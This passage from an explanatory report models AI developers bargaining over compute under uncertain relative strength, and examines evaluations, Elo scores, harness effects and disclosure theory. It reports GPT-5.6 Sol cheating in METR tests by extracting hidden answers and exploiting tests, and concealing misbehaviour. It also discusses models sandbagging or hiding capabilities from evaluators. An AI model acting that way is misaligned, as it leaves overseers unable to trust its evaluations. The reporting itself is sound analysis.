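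*Social Value of Public Information in Bargaining* (Basak, 2024) studies a different kind of strength, which is how committed each side is to its position. Each side is unsure of the other's commitment, and this causes costly delay. If public information cannot reverse which side is the stronger bargainer, learning more about the weaker side has no effect, and learning more about the stronger side is harmful. The mechanism differs from that of the test, but in both cases the value of information depends on whether it can overturn what the parties already believed.

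Historical evidence on whether information prevents war is mixed. Fey cites Ramsay (2008), who found little support for the idea that battles end wars by revealing information, and Kaplow and Gartzke, who found preliminary support for the idea that less uncertainty means less conflict. He argues that we should expect an average effect near zero if information helps in some disputes and hurts in others.

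### Who sees the result

In the example so far, it makes no difference whether the laboratory publishes the result or gives it only to A. B knows its own strength and compares A's demand with what it would get by racing. The result doesn't change what B expects from racing, so B accepts and refuses the same demands in either case.

But it matters a great deal if B doesn't know its own strength. A developer may be unsure how good its model is until someone tests it. Suppose both developers start at q = 0.5 and a test with a = 0.9 is available. If nobody runs it, both put A's chance of winning at 0.55. A demands 0.65, which leaves B with the 0.35 it would expect from racing, and B accepts. A's chance is 0.43 after a "strong" result and 0.67 after a "weak" one.

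| Who sees the result | A's demand after "strong" | A's demand after "weak" | Chance of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0% |
| Both developers | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0% |
| Only A | 0.53 | 0.77 | 27% |
| Only B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 50% |

If both sides see the result, they agree on A's chances and settle, even though the test is sometimes wrong. In the table, if only one side sees the result, the other still knows that the test took place.

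If only A sees the signal, A has the same incentive to bluff as the informed side in Leventoğlu's model. In her solution, B refuses the higher demand 6 times out of 11. A makes that demand (0.77) half the time, so the chance of a race is about 27%.

If only B sees the result, A has to choose its demand without knowing it. Demanding 0.77 gives A 0.55 on average, compared with 0.53 for the safe demand, so A demands 0.77, which leads to a race whenever the result was "strong". The same test, with the same accuracy, can therefore be harmless or lead to a race half the time, depending on who sees the result.

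B has a reason to run such a test secretly. If A believes that no one has tested the model and demands 0.65, B can accept after a "weak" result and race after a "strong" one. Racing after a "strong" result is worth 0.47 to B, compared with the 0.35 that A offers, so the secret test is worth 0.06 of the compute to B. The test would be worth less at any other demand. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) proves more generally that an offer that barely satisfies an opponent who doesn't know its own strength also gives that opponent the greatest incentive to find out. The paper mentions Russia's 1999 Zapad military exercises, which were held partly to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be.

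Gibilisco and colleagues find that the risk of war is highest when secret tests take a moderate amount of resources. If tests take a lot, no one runs them and the parties settle. If they take little, the opponent always learns its strength and the usual problem of hidden strength follows. In between, the opponent learns only some of the time, and the side making the offer cannot tell whether it has. In the example, A might demand 0.77 on the guess that B has tested its model and found it weak. If B had run no test, it would refuse, because it expects 0.35 from racing and would keep only 0.23 under A's demand. The two would then race even though neither had any private information about strength.

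The same paper cites Tchaouchev (2025), a study of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century, when it was a new weapon. Early uncertainty about how well cannons worked led to more conflict. Once states had seen them used on the battlefield, their beliefs moved closer together and conflict declined. Battlefield use was closer to a public test than to a secret one, because both sides could see what a cannon did to a wall.

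This bears on proposals for transparency about AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that more common knowledge of frontier AI capabilities would probably reduce the chance of war, but warns that a country could become more worried as it learns more about a rival's development. Transparency can also backfire when reassuring information about B leads A to demand more, as happens in the worked example at q = 0.7.

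Private learning can make conflict less likely. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a confrontation that escalates until one side concedes or a disaster leaves both with nothing. Each side has only an estimate of how much it would gain by prevailing. If both sides privately get better estimates, and the average estimate stays the same, some learn that they have less to gain than they thought and concede sooner, while others learn that they have more to gain and hold out longer. The earlier concessions have the greater effect because either side can end the confrontation by conceding.

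Each side's gain from prevailing can be expressed as a fraction of what it gets by conceding. If estimates of this fraction are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the model gives about an 84% chance of avoiding disaster. If better information spreads them evenly between 0 and 1, the chance rises to about 87%. A small improvement in only one side's information has half the effect of improving both sides' when they start out alike, but it can make disaster more likely when they start out unequal.

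Sorokin and Winter's model has no offers, so neither side can demand too much. Each side's private information is also about what that side stands to gain, and it reveals nothing about the other side's prospects. Their result is therefore consistent with secret tests of strength doing harm in the race for compute.

### How people update in practice

All of these calculations assume that the parties apply Bayes' rule correctly. Tingley and Wang (2010), in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, tested this assumption with 96 students in a game based on an international crisis. Player 1 could challenge player 2 or do nothing. If challenged, player 2 could resist or give in. If player 2 resisted, player 1 had to fight or back down. Fighting gave each player 0.5 points plus a private value, known only to that player, which a computer drew from a bell-shaped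 distribution centred on zero. A player with a high private value therefore did well by fighting.

After seeing what the other player did, each student estimated that player's private value. Students earned up to 0.5 points for an estimate, with a deduction that grew with the square of the error. Player 1 lost 0.3 points for backing down in some sessions and only 0.1 points in others. The table compares the true average value of the players who took each action with the average estimate.

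| What the other player did | True average, high cost | Estimate, high cost | True average, low cost | Estimate, low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Did not challenge | −1.87 | −1.44 | −1.80 | −1.16 |
| Resisted | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Gave in | −1.88 | −1.36 | −1.93 | −1.19 |

The students moved their estimates in the right direction but usually not far enough. In the last three rows, their estimates moved 62% to 77% of the way from zero to the true average. After the other player gave in, about a third of the students put the value at exactly zero, as though they had learned nothing. After a challenge, however, their estimates were about right or slightly too high.

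Participants did understand some of the incentives. They estimated that a challenger's private value was higher when the penalty for backing down was larger, as the theory predicts, because a player with a poor private value had more to lose by bluffing. The penalty should also have affected what player 1 inferred from resistance, but Tingley and Wang found no significant difference. They point out that player 1's estimate was irrelevant to its final choice, since its payoff from fighting depended only on its own value. People may update their estimates more carefully when their next decision depends on them, as A's demand does.

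The students were also learning from each other's choices, which is harder than reading a test result of known accuracy. If A were similarly cautious about test results, the effect would depend on the starting value of q. Suppose A treats a test that is right 65% of the time as if it were right only 58% of the time. At q = 0.5, A ignores a "strong" result that should have made it play safe, and the chance of a race stays at 50% instead of falling to about 18%. At q = 0.7, A ignores a "weak" result that should have made it gamble, and the chance of a race stays at zero instead of rising to about 25%.

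## What AI evaluations show about relative strength

The laboratory in the worked example reports either "strong" or "weak", and both developers know how often it is right. Real AI evaluations instead give scores, such as the share of a set of problems that a model solved. To estimate p from a score, A has to assume that the score measures some capability and that this capability decides who wins the race. Evaluators can check the first assumption, but they mostly leave readers to judge the second.

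### From capability to the chance of winning

Suppose both developers already know how capable they are, with x standing for A's capability and y for B's. A formula that economists often use for contests, usually named after Gordon Tullock, gives A's chance of winning as

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m measures how much a lead in capability affects the chance of winning. At m = 0, both sides are equally likely to win regardless of the lead. As m grows, the more capable side becomes almost certain to win.

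| A's lead in capability | p if m = 1 | p if m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.88 |

A contest with many rounds has a higher m than a single round, because luck averages out. If a 20% lead gives A a 0.55 chance of winning each round, A has about a 0.71 chance of winning a best-of-37 series. A lead that compounds, as Patell and Guest describe, also raises m. Copying lowers m, so a lead is worth less in a long race if a rival can copy much of it. In September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several of China's leading laboratories dispute claims of this kind.

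The value of m also determines how accurate a test must be. A strong A has a 0.7 chance of winning the race for compute, and a weak A has a 0.4 chance. At m = 1, a strong A has 2.3 times B's capability and a weak A has two-thirds of it, so even a rough test could tell them apart. At m = 5, a strong A is only 18% ahead of B and a weak A is 8% behind, so a test that is off by 15% could mistake one for the other. Estimating m would require a record of many finished races and their starting scores, and no such record exists for AI development.

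The formula also needs a scale on which "20% more capable" means something, and most test scores don't provide one. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that in October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the best Chinese model 3% behind the best American one on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, with scores of 81.1 and 83.4 out of 100. But the Chinese model missed 14% more points than the American one (18.9 compared with 16.6). The problem gets worse near the top of a scale, where a model that solves 99% of problems makes half as many errors as one that solves 98%.

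### Ratings from head-to-head games

If two systems play each other many times, their win rate can be observed directly, with no need to guess m. *Elo ratings*, which come from chess, turn such results into one number per player. The predicted chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. In a version that transfers at most 32 points per game, a player with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points by winning and loses about 20 by losing. Its rating stays the same on average if it wins 64% of the time.

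The Chatbot Code Arena, where human judges compare two models' work, uses such ratings. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5 had a rating of 1449 there. If the formula fits, judges should prefer GLM-5 to a model rated 1349 about 64% of the time.

That figure measures how often those judges prefer one model's answers to the other's on that kind of task. A race for compute also depends on money, chips and staff, and a lawsuit depends on the facts of the case, so a 64% win rate in the arena is compatible with almost any p in either contest. A single rating can mislead even within one game. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three get about the same rating, and the formula predicts an even match between any two of them.

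Some published "Elo" scores are calculated from test questions rather than games. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, using a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a question by 10, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed 93% of the time on a question that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and about one time in eight on a question that DeepSeek's model solves one time in a hundred.

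The name Elo fits this score. If exactly one of the two models solves a question, CAISI's statistical model gives a 93% chance that it was GPT-5.5, however hard the question is, and the Elo formula gives the same chance for a 460-point lead. (This assumes that the two models' errors are independent once the difficulty is fixed.) But a race to build a better model differs from a contest over test questions, and 0.93 would be a very bold guess at p.

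The single score also doesn't show how widely the gap between the models varies by subject. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's hardest cybersecurity challenges, while DeepSeek's model solved an estimated 32%. On one set of competition mathematics problems, both scored 96%.

### How one system's result depends on the measurement

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried in June 2026 to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others its submissions included exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

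| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. At 11.3 hours, the model would be about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If we measured capability by time horizon in the contest formula, with m = 1, the model's chance against a rival at 11.3 hours would be 0.5 under METR's usual rule, which puts the model at 11.3 hours, and 0.96 if cheating counted as success, which puts it at 270.

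Whether cheating should count as failure depends on the contest. The owner of the compute wants a model that meets the specification, so if the owner can detect shortcuts, cheating should count as failure. In a cyberattack, an unintended route still gets the attacker in. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

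The software around a model can affect its score as much as the scoring rule does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's newer model, scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the *harness*, the program that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in this harness, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

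OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Its launch post for the newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9%. Many reports compared that with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, as TNW noted in a correction to its own coverage, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

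ARC Prize now reports both results because they serve different purposes. A shared harness is better for comparing models, but to predict a race between developers, A would want to know how well B's model works with B's own software, since B will use that software in the race. A would then have to test its own model in the same way. Both results come from games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize cautions that these games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

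Small samples are a more ordinary problem. "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network, about 20 machines in size, on which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 runs, while the two best models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

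| Completed runs out of 10 | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 | 35% to 93% |

Ten runs are too few to tell which of the top two models is better. They are barely enough to distinguish Kimi K3 from the model that succeeded six times, because two equally good models would differ by that much about 6% of the time. The average number of steps completed makes better use of the same runs. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. More runs would improve the estimate only for this network, which has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that its designers built in for the attacker.

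### Evaluations that compare rivals

Governments that want to know who is ahead usually ask how many months separate two groups of models. An evaluator finds an older model from the leading group that performs about as well as a new model from the other group, and counts the months between their releases.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with models that developers keep on their own servers. The comparison used 70 short cybersecurity tasks and a few simulated networks, and it included two open-weight models, both Chinese: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI's headline figure was that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, however, DeepSeek's model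 did worse than a model that was 7 months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity.

CAISI covers more subjects, and its May evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier across cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performs about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as well on cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

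| Evaluator | Chinese model | What the tests covered | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects tested | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | just under 7 months |

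The two institutes agree on GLM-5.2's short-range cyber skills. This is some evidence that the measurement is accurate, but the institutes work together, so their methods may share flaws. They tested Kimi K3 jointly, and it did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the latest American models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that belongs to neither government, combines many benchmarks into a single index. GLM-5.2 scores 152.7 (interval 149.0 to 159.7) and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scores 153.2 (interval 150.8 to 160.4). The intervals overlap, so the index can't show which model is stronger. Qwen3.7-Max is Chinese but not open-weight, since Alibaba offers it only through its own service. Epoch later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

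CAISI has the clearest interest in the result. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also restricts China's access to advanced chips. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* framed an earlier evaluation as a comparison of American and Chinese models with consequences for national security. To limit bias, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. UK AISI's interests are less direct, though it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which competes with the developers whose models UK AISI tests.

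Developers have a stake in the results too. According to CAISI, the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report put V4 Pro about 2 months behind. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a longer lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had built. No model can have seen the private test's problems in training, but because it is a different test, the lower score doesn't prove that the public ones were contaminated.

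Estimating the leader's chance of winning requires converting its lead in months into a ratio of capabilities. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles about every eight months. If task length is the capability that matters, a 4-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival, and a 7-month lead makes it 1.8 times as capable. These leads give the leader a 0.59 to 0.65 chance of winning at m = 1, and a 0.85 to 0.95 chance at m = 5. UK AISI's whole range of lags therefore changes the leader's chance of winning by at most 0.1, while the choice of m changes it by about 0.3. Better tests would do little to narrow the uncertainty about m.

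Even the right m for one contest may not suit another. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on things other than having the most capable model, and Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the US, having bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. In a contest for customers with simple tasks, the model that is months behind might well be the favourite.

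All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. In the worked example, B's strength depends on a model it has shown to nobody, so a test of B's last public model gives only a minimum for what B can do.

### What a low score and a high score can prove

A low score can come from a weak model, a poor test set-up or a deliberate choice. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the most out of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. For American models, CAISI measured capability with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower the scores. Those results are closer to what the developer can do with its model than to what its customers can do.

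A developer or a system may also deliberately perform below its ability. China's AI safety framework of September 2026 warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). METR's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on what the model could do rather than on whether it behaved as intended, but METR still observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had told METR of attempts to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it might worry more if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, outsiders can't determine whether this has happened with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

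In the race for compute, a low score is weaker evidence that B is weak if strong models sometimes fail on purpose. Suppose no weak model can pass a certain test, 80% of strong models can pass if they try, and the chance that B is strong before the test is q = 0.5. If every model tries, a fail leaves a 17% chance that B is strong. If half the strong models that could pass choose to fail, that chance is 38%. A still demands 0.8 after a fail, because 38% is below its threshold of 60%, but the overall chance of a race rises from 10% to 30%. A pass still proves that B is strong, because no weak model can pass.

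High scores lose this advantage if a weak model can also get them, whether by cheating, by having seen the questions or because its developer publishes selectively. In the earlier example, a single pass on a test that is right 80% of the time raised the probability that B is strong from 50% to 80%. But suppose B runs ten such tests and publishes just one pass, if it has any. A weak B will pass at least one test 89% of the time, and a strong B almost always will. If A knows that B selects its results this way, a published pass raises the probability only to 53%. CAISI prevents this kind of selection by fixing its list of benchmarks in advance.

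Missing results are harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked for published safety results, including tests for dangerous capabilities, for 857 models released by nine large Chinese companies. Arab 48 reports that the firm found results for 31 models, or 3.6%, and that only 9 of these had results available by the time of release. SemiAnalysis stresses that a missing result doesn't prove that no test was run. When almost nobody publishes, others can infer very little about a developer's strength from its silence. What developers gain by publishing or hiding results depends on how the other side will respond.

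### How quickly results go out of date

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, three weeks after the model's release, and published it on July 17. On July 16, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which outperformed GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, The Korea Times reported, although the model had not changed.

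The trend in relative strength can be as hard to determine as the ranking. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures show the American lead on LiveBench falling from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek's September release. A later Tom's Hardware article describes a widening gap, with Chinese models possibly falling up to nine months behind as the United States tightened access to chips. The best American model then scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese one scored 47. That gap partly reflects new models and partly a change in the index, which had added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse. With m = 5, the contest formula gives the American side a 0.53 chance of winning based on the LiveBench scores and a 0.83 chance based on the later index.

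Two developers negotiating over the compute would have to decide which of these figures describes their current relative strength and how well it predicts their relative strength when the race ends. The outcome of a year-long race depends mostly on models that neither developer has built yet. Today's scores are evidence about those models only if the current leader is likely to keep its lead.

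## Revealing strength, hiding it, and proving it without giving it away

In the race for compute, a strong B gains nothing by claiming to be strong, because a weak B would make the same claim. B would do better to prove its strength through *verifiable disclosure*, which means revealing private information in a form the other side can check. For instance, B could let A run its own test on B's model. B can refuse the test but can't fake the result. According to a well-known argument in economics, refusing may not help B.

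### Why silence can give a party away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose B can be strong, middling or weak, and A thinks all three equally likely. Suppose also that the developers settle by giving A a share equal to A's estimate of its chance of winning. If racing would cost each side 0.1, this settlement gives them equal shares of what they save by not racing.

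| B's strength | A's chance of winning | B's share if it proves its strength | What B expects from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Middling | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Weak | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If B stays silent whatever its strength, A puts its own chance at 0.55, the average of the three, and B's share is 0.45. A strong B can get 0.6 by proving its strength, so it does. A then knows that a silent B is middling or weak, so it raises its estimate to 0.625, which leaves a silent B with 0.375. A middling B can get 0.45 by proving that it is middling, so it does too. Now only a weak B has reason to stay silent, so A treats silence as a sign of weakness and B gets 0.3.

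Economists call this *unravelling*. Both developers can work out the steps in advance, so they don't have to go through them one at a time. A learns B's strength in every case, and they never race. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) notes that being able to prove strength is therefore often enough to prevent the losses that hidden strength causes.

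The argument has four premises: B can prove its strength, proof is free, A knows that B has the proof, and B always gains by looking stronger.

Unravelling can stop partway if B loses something by proving its strength. Suppose the loss is equivalent to 0.08 of the block, perhaps because B's engineers have to stop work to host A's testers. A strong B still proves its strength and ends up with 0.52. A middling B would end up with 0.37 if it did the same, slightly less than the 0.375 it gets by staying silent. It therefore stays silent, and A can't tell it from a weak B.

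Whether B gains by looking stronger depends on who sets the terms. If A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in the earlier sections, a strong B gets 0.5 whether or not A believes it is strong. Suppose there are two levels of strength and A thinks B is 70% likely to be strong. Without proof, A plays safe and offers every B 0.5. If strong Bs routinely prove their strength, A can identify the weak ones and offer them only 0.2, so B's average falls to 0.41. A strong B has no reason to prefer either pattern, so both are possible. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations like this, in which a party that reveals everything gets only its no-deal value, and finds that a party can end up worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

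At q = 0.5, proof would prevent a race whenever B is strong, but A would get all of the savings. A gets 0.5 from a strong B that proves its strength and only 0.3 from racing one, so it could share the savings by promising to demand only 0.45 from any B that proves it is strong. B would have to trust A to keep that promise once A had seen the proof.

### When A does not know what B could show

Dye (1985) studied what happens when the other side can't tell whether a party has any evidence. In the example with three levels of strength, say B has a checkable test result only half the time, regardless of its strength. A strong or middling B with a result publishes it. A weak B with a result hides it and looks like a developer that has none. Against a silent B, A puts its own chance at about 0.59, which leaves B with 0.41, so a weak B gains 0.11 by hiding its result.

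A strong B with no result also gets an offer of 0.41, but it expects 0.5 from racing, so it races. This happens in one case in six. If B had a result 90% of the time, this would fall to one case in thirty, and a weak B would gain only about 0.04 by hiding.

AI developers probably resemble the first case more than the second, at least in China, where few publish safety results. A rule requiring every developer to test its models could change this even without requiring publication, because everyone would then know that a developer that published nothing still had results.

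### Tests that B runs in private

Even if A knows that B has evidence, B may choose which evidence to show. In an earlier example, B ran ten tests and published one pass, which told A almost nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) works out when such selection does harm. In its model, an expert first runs a test in public, and can then run more tests in private and show only the results it likes.

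In their example, the expert wants a listener to believe that something is good. The expert gets 0 if the listener thinks this less than one-third likely, 3 if the listener thinks it more than two-thirds likely, and 2 in between. Suppose the listener thinks it one-half likely after the public test, so the expert would get 2. The expert can then run a private test that shows for certain whether the thing is good. If the result is good, the expert reveals it and gets 3. If not, the expert says nothing and hopes to keep the 2.

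The listener can anticipate this. If it thinks the expert was more than 50% likely to have such a test available, silence lowers the listener's estimate below one third and the expert gets 0, even if the expert is honest and had no second test to run.

Selection does no harm if the expert has nothing to gain from it. If the public test had left the listener at three quarters, the expert would already have 3. The problem also disappears if the listener knows exactly how many private tests the expert can run. If the number is ten, the expert can run all ten, including useless ones if necessary, and show every result to prove it has hidden nothing.

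A can't count the tests that B runs on B's own computers. A could count them if an outside evaluator kept the questions secret and logged every attempt. A legal duty to report is less reliable. Dai and colleagues cite figures for 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to send results to the US drug regulator within a year. Only 40.9% met the deadline.

### When showing a capability weakens it

Disclosure can change who would win, as well as what A believes. If B shows what its model can do, A may copy it or find a defence against it. Green and Long describe the same trade-off for secret weapons in *Conceal or Reveal?*. Revealing a weapon can give a rival a reason to make concessions, but also lets the rival prepare for it.

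Suppose a strong B lowers its chance of winning by d if it shows its model. Its share in a settlement then falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − d. If it hides the model and races, it expects 0.5, because racing uses up 0.1. B therefore shows the model only if d is less than 0.1. The less a developer gives up by racing, the more reason it has to keep its capabilities secret.

Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it isn't unique and when the rival may be unable to counter it. In both cases d is small. A general-purpose model that rivals will match within months fits this description fairly well. A collection of undisclosed software flaws doesn't fit it, because A can fix a flaw as soon as A learns of it.

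In a review of their article, Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that states can reveal some information about their strength without revealing all of it. A navy can show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the technical data on its missiles secret. He also warns that appearances can mislead. The Soviet navy put missiles, guns and antennae in plain view on the upper decks of its ships. American ships carried their missiles inside the hull and looked weaker, although they were better by the measures that matter in battle.

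B could similarly publish a score and keep its training methods secret, but the score alone can help A. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. News that it had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have been enough to steer rival programmes away from dead ends.

### Inspections that expose something else

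An inspector checking one fact may learn others. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, B can build up its arms in secret, and A can offer B a more generous settlement if B agrees not to. For the deal to work, A must be able to monitor B well enough to catch cheating without learning how to beat B.

If we ignore the small discount for delay, B keeps to the deal when

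[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Each round of secret arming succeeds with probability λ and takes k from B's payoff. Once armed, B would be better off by G than if the deal collapsed. A can give B at most S for complying, and B loses S if A catches it or if its new arms become known. A detects a failed round with probability τ. If λ = 0.1, S = 1, G = 3 and k = 0.01, A needs at least a 21% chance of detecting a failed round to deter B from arming.

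Suppose A can reach 21% only by sending inspectors, who also learn how to beat B. In the race for compute, a deal that gives A 0.4 is safe for a strong B as long as A expects less than 0.4 from racing. Before the inspection, A expects 0.3. If what the inspectors learn raises A's chance of winning from 0.4 to above 0.5, A expects more than 0.4 from racing and does better by breaking the deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no weapons programme to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain refused the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required because it feared revealing its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the building of large warships, which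 other countries could verify through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

Limits on AI may face the same difficulty. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a limit on building them might not need inspectors. But checking what a model can do requires access to it, which may also reveal how the developer built it or where its security is weak.

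### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton look for a way to get the benefit of disclosure without this danger. They start from a model of war in which one country knows its strength, θ, and the location of a weak point, v, but its rival knows neither. An inspection would reveal both.

The same can happen to B. Suppose one of the two parts of B's network has a serious flaw, and A doesn't know which. A could try to sabotage B by attacking one part. If it picks the flawed part, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.15, but if it picks the other, A loses 0.12. With even odds, A would lose 0.01 on average by attacking, so it leaves B alone.

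If a strong B lets A inspect everything, B gets 0.6 in the settlement but then loses 0.15 to sabotage, which leaves it with 0.45. Racing is worth 0.5 to B, so it refuses inspection. A can then no longer assume that only a weak B would refuse, so unravelling fails even though B could prove its strength at any time.

*Conditional disclosure* solves this. B reveals θ and v only if A has already bound itself to divide the block according to the odds θ implies and never to use v. B then gets 0.6 and A gets 0.4, each 0.1 more than they would get from racing.

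DiGiovanni and Clifton's main theorem generalises the example to any number of parties. Suppose the parties could jointly bring about an outcome that gives each of them, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. Then some set of conditional commitments makes that outcome an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by departing from its own commitment. Some of these outcomes involve no wasteful contest.

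In the proof, the parties disclose their information to everyone who has made the agreed commitment, check what they receive, and carry out the deal. Anyone who has made a different commitment gets no information and is punished. In the race for compute, the punishment is that the race goes ahead. A weak B accepts 0.3 because it would get only 0.2 by refusing to disclose. It can't pass for strong because A acts only on information it has checked.

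Checking reports allows some agreements that Fey and Ramsay's results rule out when reports are unverified. For example, if A thinks B is only 20% likely to be strong, conditional disclosure lets A take 0.4 from a strong B and 0.7 from a weak one. A then averages 0.64, compared with 0.54 from racing, and both kinds of B also do better than by racing.

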